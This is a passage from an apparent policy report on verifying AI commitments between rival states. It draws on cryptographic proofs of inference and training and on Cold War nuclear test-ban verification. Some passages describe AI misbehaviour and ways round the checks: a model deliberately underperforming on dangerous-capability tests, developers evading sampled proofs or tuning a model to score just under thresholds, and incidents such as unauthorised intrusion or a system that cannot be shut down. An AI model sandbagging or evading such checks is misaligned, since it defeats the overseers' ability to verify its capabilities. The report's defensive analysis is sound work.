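A prover can save most of this effort by proving only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method of this kind. The prover fingerprints all the intermediate values from one run of the model. The verifier then picks one value in the output and checks that it follows from the fingerprinted weights and the values that feed into it. The verifier picks one of those values at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

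Checking isolated values would work less well, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers. In experiments on image classifiers and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the path check always exposed substitutes that behaved very differently from the promised model. Proving took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

Their main guarantee covers only substitutes whose behavior differs substantially. If a rival removed a model's safety training, most of its answers might stay the same, which could make the change harder to detect. The method also reveals real values to the verifier, so it is not zero-knowledge, and repeated checks would give a rival more and more information about the model. Anchuri and colleagues discuss ways to hide the values, but their current protocol is better suited to an auditor the developer trusts with some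 of its secrets than to a rival.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a design from November that also checks samples but keeps the weights hidden. The developer runs its model as usual and fingerprints the intermediate values. A hash then selects parts of the calculation, and the developer proves that those parts are correct to within the rounding error of its chips. Most earlier systems prove the calculations of a copy of the model with rounded weights, whose answers can differ from those of the model customers use.

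Under the default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Song chose this limit because the most likely ways of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, make nearly every part of the calculation wrong. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 percent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost about 6.6 times. A proof for a small, 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor at a lower security setting, so the design has not yet been shown to handle the largest models at a reasonable cost.

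### A list of what leaks

Song also states exactly what a verifier can learn, in a list called a leakage function. The list includes the request, the visible reply, the number of tokens, the timing, the dates of model updates and upper limits on the model's size. It excludes the weights, the number of layers, hidden instructions and the text of the model's private reasoning. To show that nothing else leaks, Song argues that a program given only the items on the list could produce a fake record that no practical verifier could tell from a real one. The argument depends on assumptions about the hash functions and the accuracy of the chips. The current version still reveals the rough shape of some models.

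Revealing most of these items to customers is harmless because AI companies already disclose them. A rival state might value them more, because update dates show how often a developer releases models, and token counts show how long a model reasons even when the reasoning is hidden.

A failed proof can also leak information. Rounding errors might occasionally stop an honest developer from producing a proof. Whether they do depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure would reveal something about those values. Song calculates that if about one request in a million fails this way, an attacker who sends about a million requests gains a real advantage. Reporting the failure as a general outage would not help, because the timing of the outage would reveal the same information. The design therefore uses tolerances that let honest runs always pass, provided that the chips round as specified.

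The question that the parties agree to answer can reveal more about a model than the proof does. South and colleagues note that their proofs reveal the general type of model, and Liang and colleagues assume that the architecture is public, although a developer may regard it as a trade secret. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026), which covers how to prove that a secret system meets a published specification, warns that in an extreme case only one system could fit the specification, so anyone could reconstruct that system however strong the cryptography.

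Liang and colleagues also let the auditor choose what to measure, such as how well the model predicts a particular document, which is a common way to tell whether the developer trained on it. They assume the auditor follows the agreed procedure, but a rival could follow it and still use it to search for particular documents in the training data. An agreement would need to limit the verifier's choice of questions, perhaps by having both sides approve a large pool and drawing from it at random after the prover has fingerprinted its model.

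### Why training is harder to prove

A test takes one run of the model per question, but training repeats millions of steps. Each step runs the model, calculates an adjustment to every weight and applies it, and the next step depends on the result. Earlier systems took minutes to prove a single step. Liang and colleagues cite one that needed about 15 minutes per training step for a fairly small image classifier. Xia and colleagues report two to four minutes for one step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

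Rounding also matters more, because a proof of training has to establish that one particular sequence of operations took place, and chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way around both problems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead of proving training is about 500,000 times that of the training itself, and they aim to reduce it to less than 10 percent.

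In this design, the developer fingerprints its training plan, data and starting weights before training begins. During training, it fingerprints intermediate values at every step, while devices on the data center's network independently fingerprint the traffic between machines. Without those devices, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a training run that never happened. The auditor then picks steps and values at random, and the developer repeats that part of the work and proves that it matches the fingerprints. If 1 percent of all the values are wrong, a check of 4,605 random values would miss the error only about once in 10^20 attempts.

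That figure applies to errors within a step the auditor has picked. If a developer cheated on 100 of a million steps and the auditor checked 1,000 at random, the auditor would have only about a 10 percent chance of checking a false step.

The design could also enforce a capability threshold set as a limit on computing operations. Each step proof would add that step's operations to a running total and show that the total was still below the agreed limit, without revealing the architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Their plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Leading developers use all three, so the plan would have to be extended to cover a typical large run.

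Some systems avoid the problem by proving facts about the finished model instead. The protocol of Liang and colleagues requires the same amount of computation however long training took, and they report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Those times are for 512 tokens and cover only the protocol's main operations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer first proves that its fingerprinted weights came from its fingerprinted data. Auditors can then request further calculations on the weights or the data. A proof about the finished model may be enough for a safety commitment about how a model behaves, but verifying a limit on the amount of training, or a ban on certain data, requires evidence about the training itself.

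### Tests that need an outside judge

Some safety tests have no answer key. To learn whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, an expert may have to read its instructions, or a laboratory may have to try a harmless version of them. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks that rely on an outside source such as an expert or a laboratory, which they call an oracle. They proved in October that no method can keep the secret data hidden for every such check, even if the prover and the verifier can take far longer than the original calculation.

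The proof resembles a search for a drug. In a huge table of molecules, random coin flips have decided whether each molecule passes each test. The prover claims to know a molecule that passes them all. A dishonest prover could pick any molecule, pretend that it passes, and send exactly the messages an honest prover would send. To catch the lie, the verifier has to ask the laboratory about that molecule, so it must know which molecule it is. A verifier that can catch a dishonest prover will therefore also learn an honest prover's secret.

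The theorem assumes random test results with no pattern to exploit, and it shows only that some checks cannot be private. It does not affect checks that are ordinary calculations, such as marking multiple-choice answers. The result also extends to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

The difficulty disappears if the outside source signs its answers. Chiesa and colleagues show that a prover can then demonstrate in zero knowledge that the signed answers support its claim, assuming only a standard kind of hash function. An expert could read the model's instructions and sign a judgment on each, and A could prove to B that enough of the judgments were favorable. The expert would still see A's secret outputs. Both sides would also have to trust the expert to judge honestly and protect the signing key, and finding such a person or laboratory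 may be harder for rival states than building the proof.

### What repeated answers reveal

Even a perfect proof reveals its answer, and the answers add up. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) includes a theorem on the least that a check can reveal. It concerns tests of whether a person wrote a text, but the reasoning applies to other yes-or-no checks. If the verifier starts out thinking that either answer is equally likely, a check that accepts honest cases with probability β and dishonest ones with probability α must leak at least

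1 − h((1 − β + α)/2) bits,

where h is the binary entropy function, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1. A check that is right 95 percent of the time in both directions leaks at least 0.71 bits, and a perfect check leaks one full bit. A more reliable check has to reveal more, whatever cryptography the designers use. If the verifier was already 99 percent sure of a pass, the answer would carry only about 0.08 bits on average.

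*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes limiting how much information such answers can reveal. An AI auditor in a sealed environment examines secret code or data and answers the verifier's questions, and a limit on questions keeps the total disclosure to about 80 bits a session. That is far too little to copy a model, since a single weight often takes up 16 bits, but it is enough to hold 11 whole-number scores from 0 to 100. The limit therefore protects the weights much better than it protects a few important facts, such as how well a model performs at cyberattacks.

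Longer explanations can reveal more than short verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a record of an exchange can remain accurate enough for its task while disclosing more and more about a secret, up to a limit. Even breaking off an exchange can disclose something. If the verifier needs only a pass or a fail, the rivals would do better to leave out the reasoning.

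### What a proof cannot settle

A valid proof establishes that the model with a certain fingerprint met the agreed condition, but not that the condition was a good one. As *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out, a model can confidently invent an answer and the proof will still be valid, because the model did compute that answer. Likewise, if a model underperforms on purpose on a test of dangerous abilities, a proof of its low score will still be valid. Proofs are therefore more convincing for promises that a model can do something, such as refuse 80 out of 100 dangerous requests, than for promises that it cannot do something.

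The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the model's behavior. A model with the same weights can behave differently under different hidden instructions, so Song includes those instructions in the fingerprint. If A proves a score for a rounded copy of its model, B still needs evidence that the copy behaves like the original.

No proof about one model can show that A has no others, so B would still have to look for undeclared computing.

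These proofs protect the prover's secrets but usually not the verifier's. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, A has to see the test questions to run them, so B cannot safely reuse them. Testing inside sealed hardware can hide the questions too, with much less computation, if both sides trust the chip.

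## What arms control shows about checking a rival

Hostile states have negotiated checks on each other's weapons since the 1950s, but they have little experience of checking each other with sealed chips or cryptographic proofs. The closest precedent for a capability threshold is a 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union at first monitored compliance from thousands of kilometers away, and later each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

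### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks on banning all nuclear tests. Technical experts had already agreed on monitoring, but according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the negotiators soon found they disagreed about how the control system would work. Inspections were the hardest part. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

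Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* traces the haggling over how many inspections to allow. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962, at two or three a year. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records that by January 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten and described the gap as narrow. In February they came down to seven.

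The two sides had still not agreed on what an inspection was. U.S. Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained that nobody had answered the question "the number of what?" The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963) contains the answer the American delegation gave on March 13. An inspection would cover an ellipse of 500 square kilometers around the tremor. The team would have 20 to 28 members, including 14 experts from the rival side and others from countries outside the two military alliances. They could move freely within the area, fly over it at low altitude and drill into the ground.

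The plan let the host close a sensitive defense site to the inspectors if it explained why in a report. The other side could then inspect the rest of the area or cancel without using up one of its seven inspections. It could also treat abuse of this right as grounds for leaving the treaty. The United States also wanted seven automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, each with a sealed recorder inside and an identical recorder outside for the host to read. The two copies of the data would have let the host see what its rival was collecting and let the rival check for tampering. Daley proposes much the same arrangement for monitoring AI.

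Seven inspections would have opened at most 3,500 square kilometers a year, or less than 0.02 percent of Soviet territory, so the amount of land can hardly explain the deadlock. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a deeper disagreement. The United States considered a promise to disarm meaningless without adequate controls, while the Soviet Union considered monitoring a country that had not yet disarmed close to espionage. Soviet allies wanted to settle the number of inspections first and the details later. The Romanian delegate also challenged the science, quoting American politicians and officials who had admitted that their earlier demands relied on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936 and contained a "monumental error".

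In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and stopped insisting on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. Underground testing then became routine, as the National Security Archive notes.

Neither three nor seven came from science alone. Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* examines test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton, and Daley draws on her history to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Instruments have known detection limits and false alarm rates, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed the geology that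 would help a cheater most, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the digging and the consequences of getting caught. Both arguments contained real science, but the science didn't determine either side's standard. Gallagher's dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, describes participants using arguments about verification to promote the security policy they already wanted.

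### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests instead of banning them. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev set the limit at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), an article with the same title as Gallagher's book, explains where the number came from. The head of the U.S. arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the United States most likely chose 150 because it would interfere least with the U.S. weapons program.

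The limit did not apply until 1976, and until then both countries could test larger warheads. Rivals negotiating an AI threshold would have the same incentive to set it above anything they planned to build, or to finish their largest projects before it took effect.

Measuring an explosion's power, or yield, from far away takes two steps. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, m, from the earliest waves to reach each station:

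m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the time the wave takes to complete a cycle, and C corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. For the main Soviet test site, *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives m = 4.48 + 0.79 log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of about 6.20 and a 300-kiloton test about 6.44, so overestimating the magnitude by only 0.24 would double the estimated yield.

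The United States had based its formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb would look bigger there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when an 80-kiloton test in Alaska measured 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula.

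When the limit took effect in 1976, the U.S. Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. A year later its scientific panel agreed to correct for the geology, but used only about half the correction the data suggested, to be sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. Sykes puts the full difference between the two sites at 0.4 to 0.5 magnitude units for typical tests. If the true difference was 0.4 and analysts subtracted only 0.2, a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 270 kilotons.

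During the 1980s the U.S. government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, but some critics thought Washington was too lenient. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that the change made apparent 300-kiloton tests at the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan count as legal.

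The evidence for the correction is strong, although the timing did look convenient. The Alaskan test took place nine years before the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, the U.S. Congress's research agency, found in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have estimated yields above 150 kilotons, and that about as many American tests did when measured the same way. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. Sykes later found that his formula agreed closely with yields that Soviet scientists published in 1989. He identified the largest underground explosion at Shagan River as a 193-kiloton test in July 1973, before the treaty existed, which rules out 300-kiloton tests there.

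A capability threshold based on training compute could produce the same kind of error. If a rival's training methods are better or worse than the verifier's, the same amount of compute will produce a different level of capability.

### What a factor-of-two error means

American officials said their seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. If a country set off many 150-kiloton explosions, 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half between 118 and 190.

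In 1987 a Defense Department official told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have had a real yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this made undetected cheating at twice the 150-kiloton limit sound almost certain. In fact, a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. The chance that two such tests would both measure that low was about 1 in 1,600, and about 1 in 64,000 for three.

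But a cheater only needs a measurement low enough for the other side to dismiss as an error, even if it is above 150 kilotons. Suppose the verifier sets its alarm threshold so that an honest 150-kiloton test would exceed it one time in 40. The table shows how often two illegal tests would set off the alarm. The calculation assumes that all the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

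| Accuracy of the method | Alarm level | Chance of catching a 200-kiloton test | Chance of catching a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 300 kilotons | 13% | 50% |
| Factor of 1.5 | 225 kilotons | 28% | 92% |
| Factor of 1.3 | 195 kilotons | 57% | 99.9% |

Even the least accurate method would have an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of three 300-kiloton tests, but only a 33 percent chance if the tests were 200 kilotons each. SIPRI's *Verification* similarly concludes that monitoring in arms control generally deters secret violations that matter militarily, but does little to stop a country from stretching a limit slightly.

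An honest country could also be falsely accused. If it carried out 20 tests right at the limit, a factor-of-two method would have about a 40 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a measurement of 160 kilotons to driving at 58.7 miles an hour where the limit is 55, which police would usually ignore. It thought a measurement of 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely. Because designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations.

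A consistent error is more dangerous than random errors, which are hard to exploit because a cheater cannot know in advance which way they will go. If the Soviet Union had known that the American formula for estimating yield always gave low results, it could have tested above the limit safely. Exploding a few devices of known yield at each site would remove most of that error, so the Office of Technology Assessment considered this calibration the most useful single improvement.

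Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces the random part. If several independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K/√Z),

where Z is the number of methods. With three methods accurate to a factor of two, F is about 1.5. Most seismologists thought that they could already achieve this for large Soviet tests, and that calibration would bring it down to about 1.3.

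The accuracy that US administrations required changed along with the technology. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted yield estimates accurate to within a factor of two, reasoning that a single hidden test slightly over the limit would bring little military benefit. The Reagan administration demanded a factor of 1.3, the accuracy it claimed for its own new measuring system. Meanwhile the Senate had not ratified the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. Ratification would have required both countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests, which would have helped settle those doubts, but they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

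### Measuring each other's explosions

The Reagan administration's system, called CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast it shortened. Scientists calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

This method revealed much more than distant seismographs did. Foreign staff would spend about ten weeks at a secret test site and examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. The cable could also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which experts could analyze to learn about the bomb's design. American engineers therefore built their equipment not to record the pulse, and the United States could insist that the Soviet equipment used in Nevada work the same way.

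Soviet officials agreed to consider on-site measurement of nuclear tests if a trial showed that it did not expose the design of the bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off one explosion at their own site while the other measured it, under 105 pages of rules. Each side handed over data on five past explosions and rock samples from its test site. The Nevada explosion was set off only for the trial, so the Americans did not have to risk an important weapon test. AI rivals could likewise try out their verification methods on a model that neither side needs to protect.

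The 45 Soviet staff in Nevada and the American team in Kazakhstan mostly got along well, but both sides remained wary. Fences surrounded the Soviet trailers and cables in Nevada. In July, Soviet inspectors found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples in crates that three members of the American team had packed, and the United States did not send the three back.

CORRTEX measured the August 17 Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine. American officials said the test was within the limit, which was quite possible given CORRTEX's margin of error. But the same administration had treated high measurements of Soviet tests as evidence of likely violations.

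The results from Kazakhstan in September were closer together. Sykes cites press reports that the American team measured the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 kilotons, using seismic stations up to 750 kilometers away. The three figures suggest that seismographs could match the on-site method without bringing a rival to the test hole, although one explosion is a small sample and the official yields were still secret in 1991.

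In September 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, 16 years after Nixon signed it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says that the steps the scientists developed during the trial made ratification possible. It also attributes the experiment to the thaw in relations under Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, so better measurement was not the only cause of ratification.

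Van der Vink and Paine also argue that the dispute was never mainly about accuracy. CORRTEX works only when a country announces a test and prepares the site, so it could not detect secret tests under a complete ban. They think that officials who opposed a complete ban promoted CORRTEX to stall. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine worked for an environmental group that ran its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so they were not neutral. But Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow the move toward a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

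### Testing the instruments first

Scientists can test monitoring methods before governments agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismic monitoring specialists, spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley considers this good evidence that joint testing can come before a political agreement, but points out that the work was slow and relied on existing arms control institutions. Technical preparation also doesn't ensure that governments will ratify a treaty. In 2003, the National Security Archive noted that the United States and other major powers had still not ratified the test ban.

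Private groups sometimes moved faster than governments. In May 1986 Paine's organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. Members of Congress then proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union. The White House refused, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. By 1988 a group of American universities had arranged a larger network with the Soviet academy, and a similar number of stations in the United States sent data to Moscow in return.

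The Office of Technology Assessment suggested using experience of this kind to tighten a treaty over time. The two countries could start with a limit of 10 kilotons, which they could already monitor well, while building a network designed to monitor 1 or 2 kilotons. Once they knew how well the network worked, they could lower the limit. An AI agreement could start the same way, with a threshold high enough for existing tools to check.

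### Missiles and fermenters

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was easier to check because it banned a whole class of large objects. Each side declared its missiles, and inspectors counted them and watched their destruction. The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991. Because the limit was zero, any missile found after the deadline was a violation, and nobody had to estimate its power. Harack and colleagues say that new methods of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

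Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side any benefit from it. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Both standards allow some minor cheating to go undetected. Destroying missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not guarantee that the treaty would last. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

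The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no permanent international system for checking compliance. This is partly because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, so an inspector who counts fermenters learns little. To find out what a plant makes, inspectors might have to study processes that are commercially valuable and have nothing to do with weapons. Daley also blames ordinary politics. Talks on an inspection protocol broke down amid disputes over trade secrets, defensive biological research and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to resolve, but better instruments would not have settled all of them.

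AI has features of both. Large data centers are fixed and visible, like missile silos, but the work inside them is as hard to classify from outside as the contents of a fermenter. So rivals will probably find it easier to count chips than to agree on how to inspect their use. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to be especially hard to check, even after five years of serious effort.

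### Where the comparison fails

When workers destroy a missile in front of inspectors, that missile is gone. If inspectors find a banned missile years later, its owner can still destroy it. But a developer that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have another copy, and it doesn't need a factory to make one.

Seismographs around the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion whether or not the country that set it off cooperates. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, so Harack and colleagues base their proposals on cooperative checks of AI chips, which are physical objects and easier to control than data or algorithms.

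The reassuring result about random errors is also weaker for AI. An AI developer that has the test questions can run them in private as often as it likes and submit a version of the model that happens to score just under the threshold, whereas a country could not set off the same bomb several times and report only the lowest measurement.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did. Even the 150-kiloton limit lost some of its importance before ratification, because missiles became more accurate and designers got better at predicting the results of large explosions from small ones. Better algorithms could soon let an AI developer reach a forbidden level of ability with a permitted amount of training. Developers can also make an existing model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers, which involves no new training run to declare. Daley therefore treats training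 compute as a useful warning sign that will need replacing.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons and the test sites, so they could decide what to show a rival. Private companies own most of the leading AI models and much of the computing power, and cloud providers and chipmakers would have to help with the checks. Each of these companies has secrets to protect from the others as well as from the foreign rival. The biological weapons talks, where companies' trade secrets became an obstacle, may be a better guide than the nuclear tests.

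The most serious difference is strategic. When the 150-kiloton limit took effect, each superpower assumed the other had already tested the large warheads it needed, so neither expected the limit to put it at a disadvantage. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting rough equality and the ability to destroy each other. Neither condition would hold if the winner of an AI race could gain a lasting monopoly.

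Daley replies that the comparison is "methodological, not strategic": rivals can learn from past treaties how to reason about what they can observe, what an inspection reveals and how much doubt to accept, but the treaties cannot show that the United States and China would benefit from a deal. This seems right for much of the arms control record. Whatever the balance of power, negotiators can define an inspection before arguing about how many to allow, calibrate a measurement on both sides' systems, and decide in advance which results will count as a violation.

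But rivals need some political goodwill even to test their methods. In 1988, the scientists could visit each other's test sites only because relations between their governments had improved. The private seismic stations of 1986 needed less goodwill because they required the host country's consent but no treaty. Daley suggests starting AI verification at a similar level, with trials that are unofficial or run separately by each country. AI companies, chipmakers and independent scientists would test what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. He wants them to work in short cycles, revising their methods as they go, because AI rivals cannot wait two decades for the results.

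## Incident notification between rival states

Rivals need less goodwill to agree to report accidents than to open test sites to each other's scientists, because each side promises only to tell the other when something has gone wrong. Such a promise is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting its arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union made such promises to each other during the Cold War, and the United States and China are now trying to do the same for AI.

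### Three Cold War agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in September 1971 to keep an accident with a nuclear weapon from starting a war. They signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972, after years in which their navies had harassed each other and their ships had sometimes collided. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which is open to all states, within months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986.

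| Agreement | What calls for a notice | What the notice contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | An unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, or unidentified objects on missile warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war; some planned missile launches | No fixed list | "Immediately"; in advance for launches |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft; collisions and other incidents | Radio warnings to mariners; reports through naval attachés | Usually three to five days ahead for warnings; none for reports |
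| Early Notification, 1986 | An accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its likely cause, the release, the weather and protective measures | "Forthwith", with updates |

Under the 1971 agreement, each side judges for itself whether an incident could create a risk of war. In November 1979, a training scenario got into a live American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. The false alarm reached the newspapers, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Jimmy Carter, whose officials rejected the complaint. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistakenly reported American missile launches. The Soviet Union kept the false alarm secret, and it became public only in the 1990s.

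The Incidents at Sea Agreement has a natural advantage, because both navies usually witness the incident and neither gains much by hiding it. Their officers also met every year to review complaints. But the rules did not cover submerged submarines, and an American and a Russian submarine collided near Murmansk in 1992. The rules also applied only on the high seas. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

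The Soviet Union took more than 60 hours to announce the Chernobyl accident, and did so only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident was meant to prevent a repeat, but governments have not always given notice. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists traced the material to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, and Russia denied responsibility. A government could also argue that the convention did not require notice, because the amounts that reached other countries were harmless.

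### Why notification is easy to trade

Rival states can agree to notify each other of AI incidents without giving up a weapon, a model or a lead. The country that receives a notice can protect itself, and the country that sends one is less likely to have its accident mistaken for an attack. A country that leads in AI and one that trails can therefore both accept notification, even if they could never agree on a capability threshold.

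Notification can also survive when other cooperation breaks down. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

### Why silence is hard to verify

A country that has had no incidents and a country that hides them both send nothing. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A is honest and would report every serious incident, and that otherwise A would report none. If such incidents happen once in five years on average, an honest A has an 82 percent chance of having nothing to report in a given year. After one silent year, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A is honest only from 50 percent to 45 percent.

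If incidents happen twice a year on average, an honest A would have only a 14 percent chance of a silent year. After such a year, B's estimate should fall to 12 percent. Silence is therefore informative when the agreement covers events common enough that an honest party would sometimes have to report one. An agreement that covers only catastrophes may go unused for years without either side learning whether the other would keep it. But covering smaller events means more notices, which increase collateral disclosure and may cause an urgent warning to get lost among routine ones.

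### Making it riskier to stay silent

The most direct remedy is for someone else to detect the incident. Victims of a cyberattack may notice it, and security firms may trace it. But outsiders are unlikely to notice a model that misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network.

As with other kinds of cheating, detection can deter silence without being certain. Suppose reporting harms A by c, through embarrassment and leaked details. If A stays silent, B finds out with probability q, and discovery harms A by d. Reporting is the better choice on average when

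c ≤ q × d.

Suppose, with invented values, that state A loses c = 10 by reporting an incident and d = 40 if outsiders discover one it hid. Outsiders then need to find at least one in four hidden incidents to leave A no reason to hide them. If A can report without facing sanctions or lawsuits over what it admits, c might fall to 5, and finding one in eight would be enough.

Aviation offers a model for this kind of protection. In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA program within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. For AI, the protection would have to cover governments, companies that report promptly, and employees who speak up. Two states could agree, for example, that a notice is not an admission of liability. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could then act recklessly and escape the consequences by reporting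 it.

Employees can also expose incidents that a company or government wants to hide, and so could outside evaluators embedded in an AI company. But a whistleblower who gives a secret directly to a foreign rival might be prosecuted for espionage, so whistleblowers would probably have to report to a domestic regulator or a neutral body that both governments accept.

The agreement also has to define an incident by facts that people can check. A good definition would name specific events, such as an AI system entering outside computers without permission, a developer losing the ability to shut a system down, or model weights leaving a company's control. A vaguer definition, such as "a serious threat to security," would let a government decide that an embarrassing event was not serious. The deadline for notice should run from when a company first has good reason to suspect one of these events,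 since it could otherwise postpone notice by delaying its investigation.

Hash commitments would make it harder to alter a company's security logs later. Every hour, a machine that the company's AI models cannot reach would compute a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the latest logs, and the company would send it to its rival or to a neutral body. The company would send a hash whether or not anything had happened, so sending one would not reveal an incident. If the rival later had good grounds for suspicion, the company would show it the logs for the hours in question, and the rival could check them against the hashes.

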